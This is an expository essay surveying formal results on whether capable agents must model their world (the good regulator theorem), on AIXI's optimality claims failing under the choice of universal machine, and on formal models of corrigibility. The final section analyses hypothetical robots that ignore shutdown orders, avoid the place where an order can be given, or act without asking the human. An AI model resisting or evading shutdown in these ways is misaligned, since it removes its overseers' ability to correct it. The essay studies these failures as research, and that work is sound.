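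Thornley has also conceded a weaker form of Wentworth and Lorell's worry. An agent normally resists changes to its preferences because they would later lead it to act in ways it now dislikes. This reason doesn't apply when the agent has a gap between two options, because acquiring a preference for one of them leads to no choice it now dislikes. In his reply to a commenter, Thornley said he was still looking for a way to make agents keep their gaps.

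## The good regulator theorem: a 1970 result that says less than its title

The good regulator theorem is supposed to show that a capable agent must contain a model of the world. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a control tower does with an airport's traffic. Engineers had treated modelling the system as one of several ways to design a regulator. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that it was necessary, and concluded that the brain must model its environment.

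If the theorem's title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", alignment researchers could expect every capable AI system to contain a model, and could look for that model in a trained network to learn what the system predicts. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a paper on whether people can keep advanced AI under control, cites the result as proved. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani found psychologists and neuroscientists citing it in the same way, as well as a guide for new robotics students that uses it to argue that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

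The theorem is true, and its proof takes about a page, but it establishes much less than the paper's title claims. Conant and Ashby, who proved it, were the first to overread it.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule p(R|S) that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it can respond to S directly and can act at random.

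Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and an optimal regulator makes it as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, R = h(S). "Simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't randomise when it has no need to.

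Suppose a museum controls the light in a gallery with shutters and a lamp. The sky is dark, overcast or sunny, each with probability 1/3, and the brightness of the room in lux is:

| Action | Dark | Overcast | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutters closed, lamp on | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shutters half open, lamp off | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Shutters fully open, lamp off | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never leaves the outcome in a given state to chance. For example, a regulator might produce 50 lux under a dark or overcast sky, but toss a coin between half-open and fully open shutters when it is sunny. The room is then at 50 lux five times in six and at 100 lux otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always choosing half-open shutters when it is sunny would reduce the entropy to zero. Any regulator that mixes outcomes in this way can lower the entropy of the outcome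 by shifting probability towards the more common one, so no such regulator is optimal.

An optimal regulator may still randomise between actions that lead to the same outcome. Replacing each random choice with a fixed one leaves the entropy unchanged and makes the action depend only on the state.

### A "model" that ignores the weather

In the museum, closing the shutters and turning on the lamp gives 50 lux under any sky. A regulator that always does this has zero entropy and never randomises, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators. Its action is a constant function of the sky, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the sky, even though it needs no window or light sensor and examining it would reveal nothing about the weather.

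Some optimal regulators are not models even by this definition. If the regulator tosses a coin under an overcast sky to choose between the lamp and fully open shutters, the room is still always at 50 lux, but the action is no longer a function of the sky. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Thobani doubts that this is always true, because a device without noise may be harder to build than a noisy one.

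The word "every" in the title is thus too strong. So is the abstract's statement that the best regulators must be isomorphic to the system, because isomorphism normally requires a one-to-one match and h can assign the same action to every state. Conant and Ashby themselves warned that isomorphism has so many definitions that one could assert almost anything, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions".

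The word "good" is also misleading. If the lamp produced 5,000 lux instead of 50, the only optimal regulator would leave it on permanently, which would fade the pictures. A regulator that gave 50 lux by day and darkness at night would count as worse, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Conant and Ashby first described a more natural criterion, that the outcome should fall within a set of good ones, but they used entropy for the proof. They may have thought that the hard part is keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that the designer can choose the range. Thobani credits this defence to a reviewer.

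A short note, *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), compares this kind of "model" with what reinforcement learning systems learn. Model-free systems learn which action to take in each state without learning to predict what happens next. The function h contains essentially the same information, so an AI system can satisfy the theorem without a world model in AI researchers' usual sense.

### The critics and the lag

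John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote in a 2016 blog post that he got stuck on the 1970 paper. The paper used basic notation in nonstandard ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion, so he guessed at the core of the theorem and worked from that. Someone later asked for a rigorous proof on a StackExchange site, and the question was still unanswered in 2024, about five years after it was posted.

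In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the 1970 paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he had ever seen in mathematics, and its claim "simply false" in the usual sense of "model". He pointed out that a regulator could count as a model of a complicated system just by copying the system's state to its output.

He also objected to the assumption that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that receives information about the disturbances, but their proof is about one that reads the system's state directly, and they don't mention that these are different problems. Since the second regulator sees only the state, it is unsurprising that its action depends only on the state.

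The overreading is in the paper's own title, so the lag before someone publicly stated the fault starts in 1970. It is about 45 years if Baez's post counts as the first such statement, and about 50 if only Wentworth's does. Baez complained mainly that the paper was unclear, whereas Wentworth said that its headline claim was false, so 50 years is the better estimate. An undated primer by Daniel Scholten could shorten the lag. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) recounts Scholten's observation that a thermostat would count as good if it almost always heated a room to 350°F. But that is an objection to the word "good", not to "model".

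### What Wentworth's version proves

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator data X instead of the state S itself, and assumed that X is enough to work out S. The original proof still holds, and its conclusion is less trivial because the regulator must now ignore any differences in X that don't change the state inferred from it.

He then replaced low entropy with high expected utility and allowed X to leave some doubt about S. The simplest optimal action is then a function of the posterior, the probability of each possible state given X. This still describes only behaviour. The regulator acts as if it had calculated these probabilities and then chosen an action, but it may not do so internally.

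To show that a regulator must actually store a model, Wentworth needed four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximise expected utility.
- Information arrives in two batches, X and then Y, and the regulator acts only after the second, so it has to keep something from X in a memory M.
- M contains as little information as possible without making the decisions worse.
- Y can change the task enough that, for any two different posteriors, some value of Y makes different actions best.

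Under these conditions, M is the posterior in some one-to-one encoding.

Suppose a hotel receptionist reads a barometer in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague who will advise guests in the morning. A falling reading and a low reading both mean an 80% chance of rain, a steady one means 50% and a high one means 20%. If guests ask only whether to take an umbrella, which is worth doing when the chance of rain is above 40%, the note can be a single "yes" or "no". If some guests may instead ask whether to postpone a walk, which is worth doing only above 65%, the note must also distinguish 80% from 50%. In neither case does the colleague need to know whether the reading was falling or low, so the shortest note that works for both questions records only the chance of rain.

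The fourth condition excludes the regulator that always turns on the lamp. It faces only one task, and the same action is best whatever the sky is like, so its memory can be empty.

One reader, who said he couldn't evaluate the mathematics himself, took Wentworth's result to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. This follows only if the networks meet the result's conditions, but real networks don't make perfect decisions or store the minimum amount of information. Wentworth didn't show that a network that nearly meets the conditions must store something close to the posterior. The work on natural latents shows that the approximate version of a result can fail even when the exact version is true.

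Wentworth also left open whether the version with imperfect knowledge holds for entropy. Entropy is harder to handle because the best action for one input can depend on what the regulator does for the others. In the museum, 50 lux is the right target on a sunny day only because the room is at 50 lux on other days. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for entropy with imperfect knowledge.

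### Thermostats and springs

Later writers mostly agreed on what the original theorem establishes. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls it correct but trivial. Harwood restated it as the claim that a good regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state, and deliberately did not address what counts as a model. When a surprised reader asked whether this was really the whole theorem, Harwood quoted the original statement and agreed that it had nothing to do with modelling.

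Harwood's main example was a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature and responds to them. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that ordinary thermostats measure the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z. Information from S reaches R only through Z, and Z depends on R, so there is a feedback loop that the theorem's set-up doesn't contain. Harwood suggested splitting the loop into time steps, with the temperature at one step affecting the controller at the next. Kennaway wasn't convinced, because a room thermostat works in continuous time. Another commenter thought the time steps could work if there was a delay between the controller's action and its effect.

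Conant and Ashby had discussed feedback of this kind and called it primitive. They preferred regulators that detect the cause of a disturbance, as a cow's skin detects cold air before its blood cools, though they thought much of their argument would apply to feedback too. Kennaway's objection still matters for the popular version of the theorem, because a thermostat is the usual example of a simple regulator with a "model". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which accepts the theorem as proof that regulators need internal models, uses the thermostat as an example.

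The internal model principle, a control engineering result from the 1970s, is stricter and applies to feedback systems. Under its conditions, the controller's states must match those of the disturbance source one to one. Once regulation is perfect, the controller's state must also evolve by a fixed rule of its own. A controller whose state never changes can't meet these requirements if the disturbances vary.

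Thobani argues that even these criteria are too weak. He describes a bicycle whose suspension spring has a different length for every height of the ground under the wheel. With suitable definitions of the states, the spring meets all the criteria, but only because the ground is pushing on it. Nobody could use the spring alone to predict the next bump, and Thobani would call something a model only if an agent can use it to make predictions. Part of the principle's conclusion is also one of its assumptions, namely that the controller's state is some function of the disturbance's state.

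### Newer theorems about world models

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given record. It treats the world and the regulator as deterministic programs that exchange data for a fixed number of steps. The regulator is good if the record of outcomes is simpler with it than without it. This criterion applies to a single history and needs no probabilities for the states. But like the entropy criterion, it doesn't measure whether the outcomes are desirable, so a regulator that kept a gallery at a constant 5,000 lux could still pass.

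Artificial life researchers have built systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from these systems in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*. They doubt that the 1970 theorem generalises easily beyond its restricted set-up, and instead prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model of its environment. Their theorem covers far more agents, but the model may be trivial, and it belongs to the observer's interpretation. Researchers therefore can't infer from the theorem that they would find anything like a map inside the agent.

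*General agents need world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming much more about what the agent can do. The agent must succeed reasonably often at a wide range of goals that take many steps. Its environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Richens and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, anyone who can set the agent's goals and watch its choices can estimate those probabilities.

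For example, suppose the delivery robot falls on the icy lane with probability 0.2, and someone offers it a choice of two goals for its next 100 trips, to fall at most k times or to fall more than k times. Its first move shows which goal it chose. A perfectly competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 19 or less and "at most k" when k is 20 or more, so an observer can infer from where the choice switches that the chance of a fall is about 0.2. Goals that cover more trips give more accurate estimates, while agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal the probabilities.

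A regulator that always takes the same action would fail such a test, so this theorem avoids the triviality of the 1970 result. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores the probabilities in a form it uses for planning. It also requires the agent to be competent at some very odd goals. A robot trained only to deliver parcels may not respond sensibly to a request to fall more than 19 times, and the proof then gives no way to extract a model from it.

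## AIXI: optimality claims undone by the choice of universal machine

Richens and colleagues assume an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an attempt to define the best such agent mathematically. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives simpler ones more weight. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so nobody can build it, but theorists treat it as a standard for real agents. Hutter argued in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

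### Weighing every environment

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule, possibly a random one, for producing these observations and rewards. Its weight is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is its algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity: the length of its shortest program, in bits. If V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that a policy π can expect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then AIXI follows the policy with the highest weighted total:

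Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments. As AIXI gains experience, environments that predicted it badly lose weight.

Suppose only two environments are still consistent with AIXI's observations. In one, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing, and the shortest program for this environment is 5 bits long. In the other, only the right button gives a reward, and the shortest program is 8 bits long. The weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so AIXI assigns the left button eight times the probability of giving a reward and presses it.

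A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, and a universal Turing machine can run the programs of all the others, so choosing a universal machine is much like choosing a programming language. A new language could use the one-bit program "0" to produce the environment where the right button pays, and run every program from the old language with a "1" in front of it. It could still express everything the old one could, but that environment would now need only 1 bit and its rival 6. AIXI would then assign it 32 times the probability of its rival and press the right button instead.

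### Why the choice of machine seemed harmless

AIXI extends a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, which weighs all computable explanations of a sequence. For any sequence that a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity. Changing the universal machine changes that complexity by at most a constant, so it adds only a limited number of errors. Most inequalities in this field hold only up to such a constant, and *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) calls the choice of machine usually irrelevant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in the field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

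In 2000 Hutter wrote that AIXI depended "(slightly)" on the choice of universal machine, and by analogy with sequence prediction he expected it to be "universally optimal". In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he still expected the choice to make no essential difference, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this.

In his first paper, Hutter had described the weak point of the analogy between predictors and agents. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. In his example, two environments differ only in which first action leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1, and which leads to hell, where it is always 0. No agent that starts without knowing its environment can do well in both, so an optimality theorem for AIXI could not guarantee good performance in every environment.

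Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The short proof is that such a policy would have a higher weighted total than AIXI, which has the highest by definition. The same reasoning shows that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal", meaning that any policy that gains on AIXI in some environments loses at least as much in others, after weighting. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the weighted total Υ itself as a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest, again by definition.

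Hutter presented Pareto optimality as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an optimal agent. In 2009 he called it important support for the claim that AIXI is universally optimal, but wrote that a convincing notion of optimality was still missing.

### An agent that stops exploring

The 2000 paper also claimed that AIXI's proportion of wrong decisions would fall towards zero in every environment "of relevance". Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions of this idea. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every environment. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs its average shortfall over time to go to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough. In a book published between the two papers, Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard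 in all computable environments.

Laurent Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), disproved the conjecture that AIXI eventually acts optimally in every computable environment. AIXI eventually stops exploring because it expects to lose more by trying an unfamiliar action than it could gain. If that expectation is wrong, it never finds out. The proof covers every agent that starts with a fixed prior and maximises expected reward, so the conjecture fails for every choice of universal machine.

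Lattimore and Hutter then showed that no agent can meet the strong standard, at least for computable discount functions. For example, suppose a machine has two levers, where the left one always pays 0.5 and the right one pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pulling the right lever three times in a row, since doing so repeatedly would keep its value below the best possible. A second machine is identical until the agent has stopped, but afterwards pays 1 on the third consecutive pull of the right lever and on every later pull of that lever. The best plan is then worth 0.81, but the agent never makes the third pull and never gets more than 0.5.

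Some agents meet the weak standard under common forms of discounting, but none of them is computable. For any computable policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They take any computable policy, however bad, and construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts a large weight on an environment that permanently punishes any departure from that policy.

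Suppose the delivery robot runs AIXI, and the policy is to take every parcel on a detour through the next town. The detour makes the parcels late, so each trip earns 0.2 instead of the 0.7 it would earn on the usual long road. In the dogmatic environment, the detour gives the results that an ordinary prior would predict, but the first trip by any other route reduces all rewards to 0 forever. Suppose this environment has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture of all environments has a weight of 0.05. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the robot assigns probability 10/11 to the dogmatic environment.

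The detour is worth 0.2 under both hypotheses. Trying another route is worth nothing with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The robot therefore takes the detour, and would even if the long road had a perfect reward under the ordinary mixture.

The two hypotheses make identical predictions about the detour, so their probabilities are still 10/11 and 1/11 after the robot has taken it a million times. Only a trip by another route could distinguish them, and the robot won't risk one unless the detour's expected reward falls below 0.09.

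Reducing the ordinary mixture's weight makes the robot obey even worse policies. The last column gives Leike and Hutter's bound on how many extra bits a program for an ordinary machine needs to run on the dogmatic one:

| Weight of ordinary mixture ÷ weight of dogmatic environment | Probability of dogmatic environment | The robot obeys any policy that earns more than | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
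| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 1/100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 7 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

Ten extra bits hardly matter to a predictor, because its error bound rises only in proportion to the number of bits, but they can reduce an agent's reward from 0.7 per trip to 0.002.

A dogmatic prior can even make AIXI predict sequences badly when it is rewarded for correct guesses. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that guesses one bit in three correctly. On a suitable universal machine, AIXI follows this policy and does worse than tossing a coin. It does succeed if it looks only one step ahead, because whenever it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, following the policy is worth almost nothing and it loses little by deviating.

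They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. It comes from a universal machine on which every program begins with random bits, one for each step of the agent's life, that scramble the agent's actions. The agent's choice of action then has no effect on its expected reward, so every policy is optimal. The machine is contrived, since each of its programs must have at least as many bits as the agent's life has steps.

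### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. The example of the walker from the complete class theorem shows why. The umbrella scores higher than the coat in both rain and dry weather, so the coat isn't Pareto optimal. But if a blizzard is also possible, and the coat scores 9 in it and the umbrella 3, then no other option is at least as good as the coat in all three kinds of weather, so the coat becomes Pareto optimal.

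For any two policies that behave differently, the set of all computable environments contains one where the first does better than the second. For example, compare a policy of doing nothing with a rival that sometimes acts. There is an environment that leads up to the rival's first action, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that point and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

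Balanced Pareto optimality and the intelligence score do distinguish between policies, but they depend on the machine that supplies the weights. An examiner could note AIXI's first action and then choose a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which this action leads to hell and every other leads to heaven. AIXI would score at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently would score at least 0.999. An examiner could also choose a machine on which a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the top score. Even when the examiner uses an ordinary machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its builder used a dogmatic one.

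Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI's remaining optimality results are all either trivial or subjective, and called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. This does not refute the 2002 proofs. Pareto optimality and the top score had been wrongly taken as evidence that AIXI is the best agent in some absolute sense, though Hutter's own caveats make this a mild case. The claim that AIXI learns to act optimally was false.

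### Who found the faults, and how long it took

Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-wrote the correction. He had also co-edited the conference volume that contained Orseau's refutation, and the following year he co-wrote the paper that reported and extended it. Like Turner, who later criticised his own power-seeking theorems, Hutter helped narrow the theory he was known for.

The lag was ten years for the claim about learning, from 2000 to 2010, and thirteen for Pareto optimality, from the 2002 proof to 2015, although the argument that every policy is Pareto optimal fits on a page. The remark that the choice of machine matters only slightly stood for fifteen years, or fourteen if one counts a 2014 paper by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which Leike and Hutter credit with anticipating the danger. Hutter acknowledged in 2009 that nobody had proved independence, but he didn't say that the claim was false.

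### What survived and what replaced the old claims

AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, whichever universal machine it uses, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

Hutter's 2002 paper also contains a theorem about restricted sets of environments. If there is a policy whose average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of a set, then the average reward of an agent that weighs the members of that set as AIXI does will also approach the optimum in each of them. The set of all computable environments has no such policy, because it includes the choice between heaven and hell, so applying the theorem to AIXI itself would be an assumption failure. The theorem applies to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always return to any state it has left, provided the agent plans further and further ahead over time.

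For the general case, theorists changed how the agent explores. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent and is weakly asymptotically optimal on every universal machine. An agent using Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero.

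A robot with the dogmatic prior above would draw the dogmatic environment about ten times in eleven and take the detour. Sooner or later it would draw a different environment and take another road. If nothing terrible happened, it would permanently drop the dogmatic hypothesis.

If the dogmatic environment were real, however, the same trip would ruin the robot, yet the robot would still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can do better once every action earns 0. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this problem in 2011, and it led Leike and Hutter to doubt that weak asymptotic optimality was a good standard. They also noted that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it predicts that exploring will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. The Thompson sampling paper gives a stronger guarantee for environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. There, the agent's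 regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, explains that no agent can have this guarantee in general, because some environments contain traps.

AIXI's defenders could also try to exclude bad machines. The physicist Markus Müller looked for natural machines by considering how easily machines simulate each other, but the probability distribution he hoped to find doesn't exist. Defenders could instead accept only machines that can translate programs to and from a reference machine by adding a few bits. But they would still have to choose the reference machine, and the table above shows how much damage a few bits can do.

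Recent papers have not settled the choice of universal machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the preference for simple environments is mathematically motivated and "not an arbitrary choice". This defends weighting by simplicity, but a dogmatic prior does that too, measuring simplicity on an unusual machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) has a theorem closely related to the lemma that Leike and Hutter used to build their priors. It draws the partial conclusion that a class of natural machines, if there is one, can't allow arbitrary weights. It also explains why bad decisions are possible despite Solomonoff's guarantees for prediction, since his error bound is finite for every sequence but can be arbitrarily large for a particular one.

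*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that learn alongside other agents, recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling. It attributes AIXI's failure to learn optimal behaviour to bad priors, which understates the problem, because Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a more general utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous. That policy is still optimal with respect to a weighted mixture of environments, so the new agent presumably depends on the choice of universal machine, as AIXI does.

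## Formal models of corrigibility: the off-switch game and Harms's measure

The power-seeking theorems give one reason to expect that an AI system would resist being switched off. In 2015, Nate Soares and his co-authors defined a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives to resist (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). They tried to alter a utility function so that a robot would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

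*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that doesn't know exactly what its user wants and treats her use of the off switch as evidence. The paper's theorem is true, and later authors studied what happens when its assumptions fail. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and wrote a formula to measure corrigibility itself. He later found that an AI maximising this measure would have a reason to ruin the world.

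### Deferring to someone who knows better

The robot in the off-switch game is designed to maximise a human's utility, but it is uncertain how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It assigns probability 0.6 to this being worth +1 to the owner and probability 0.4 to it being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot defers and the owner never makes mistakes, she approves only when the action is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. The robot gains 0.4 by deferring, which equals the expected loss she prevents.

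Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility.

Now suppose the owner chooses wrongly with probability e. She approves a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

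0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e.

This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | The robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In each row, the robot defers only if the human would choose wrongly less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is certain defers only to someone who never errs, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved. The two cases in that proof's formula are swapped. As printed, the formula would make deferring optimal whatever the human did, but the result is correct.

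*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers the general case, with any beliefs about the action's value and any error rates. Its main theorem also mistakenly uses the probability that the human is right, where the proof correctly uses the probability that she is wrong. If the human is never wrong, the printed theorem would give deferring a value of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

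### What the original paper conceded

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called human rationality a strong assumption and gave an example in which relying on it would be dangerous. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

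They also analysed a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1 and the example's values of +1 and −1, she errs about 27% of the time, and deferring is worth 0.33, which is still better than acting. If the values were +10 and −10, she would err only about once in 22,000 decisions.

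Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty makes it more deferential but less useful. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed further limits in their conclusion. The game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. They left errors in the robot's model to future work.

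### A robot with a sign error

Carey discussed those errors about ten months later in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. The off-switch game is a simple case of CIRL.

In Carey's example, the robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan. The risky plan is worth 2 in half the cases and −50 in the other half, and the human knows which case she is in. The robot has the right reward formula with probability 0.9. Otherwise a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky plan at 54 when it is really worth −50.

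The faulty robot chooses the risky plan whatever the human recommends, because it believes this plan is better in both cases. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's expected result by 2.5. Even if she always gives the best advice, her expected result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Her order tells it which case it is in, but its formula assigns a high value to the risky plan in both. Carey then tried several repairs, and for each he asked whether the human had any strategy with a positive expected result:

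| Design | What the faulty robot does when she wants it off | Can her expected result be positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores her | No |
| Robot must obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | Yes |
| Must obey, but can avoid the place where she can give the order | Avoids it | No |
| Also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, it is 0 |
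| Gets compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the order costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Gets compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the order pays a little | Avoids it | No |

In the second design, for example, she can always recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

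The last two rows show tests of a version of utility indifference, in which the robot receives as much utility for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This removes its reason to resist the order, but the result then depends on any small gain or loss from avoiding it. Carey thought a small gain was as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the parts of its off switch.

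These negative results depend partly on the size of the loss. If the risky plan's possible loss were less than 29, the human would come out ahead on average even with no off switch. But in the first design, the faulty robot, which is the kind an off switch is meant for, would ignore her whatever the size of the loss.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the robot updates correctly on what the human does. Carey's robot violates that assumption because its reward formula is wrong, and he noted that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. He argued that the theorem would apply if designers could guarantee a flawless prior and reward formula, but that an off switch exists for cases where other safeguards have failed. He wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that the rest of the system had no incentive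 to remove. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within CIRL, but didn't construct one.

### A robot that knows something the human doesn't

Carey's robot resists shutdown because it is faulty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that a flawless robot may also bypass a rational human if each knows something the other doesn't.

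In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code written for one of the two versions, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
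| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human doesn't know which code the assistant has. With version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. The expected value of always asking is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she can refuse with version 1.0 and agree with version 2.0. They avoid the crash and receive the other three payoffs, for an expected value of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies, so an assistant that always deferred would serve her worse.

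The original theorem is the special case in which the assistant has no useful information of its own. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human's observations contain everything relevant in the assistant's. If the assistant's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, deference does not increase steadily as the human learns more.

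They showed this by adding a version 1.1. The assistant now has code of type A or B, with these values:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, which gives an expected value of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking gives 7/6, but running code A without asking gives 8/6, so the assistant defers less even though she knows more. The extra information lets the pair avoid just the −5, provided the assistant asks only about code B.

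Letting the assistant tell the human which code it had would solve the file-deletion problem. The assistant could then always defer, and the expected value would rise to 2. But limited communication can make an assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

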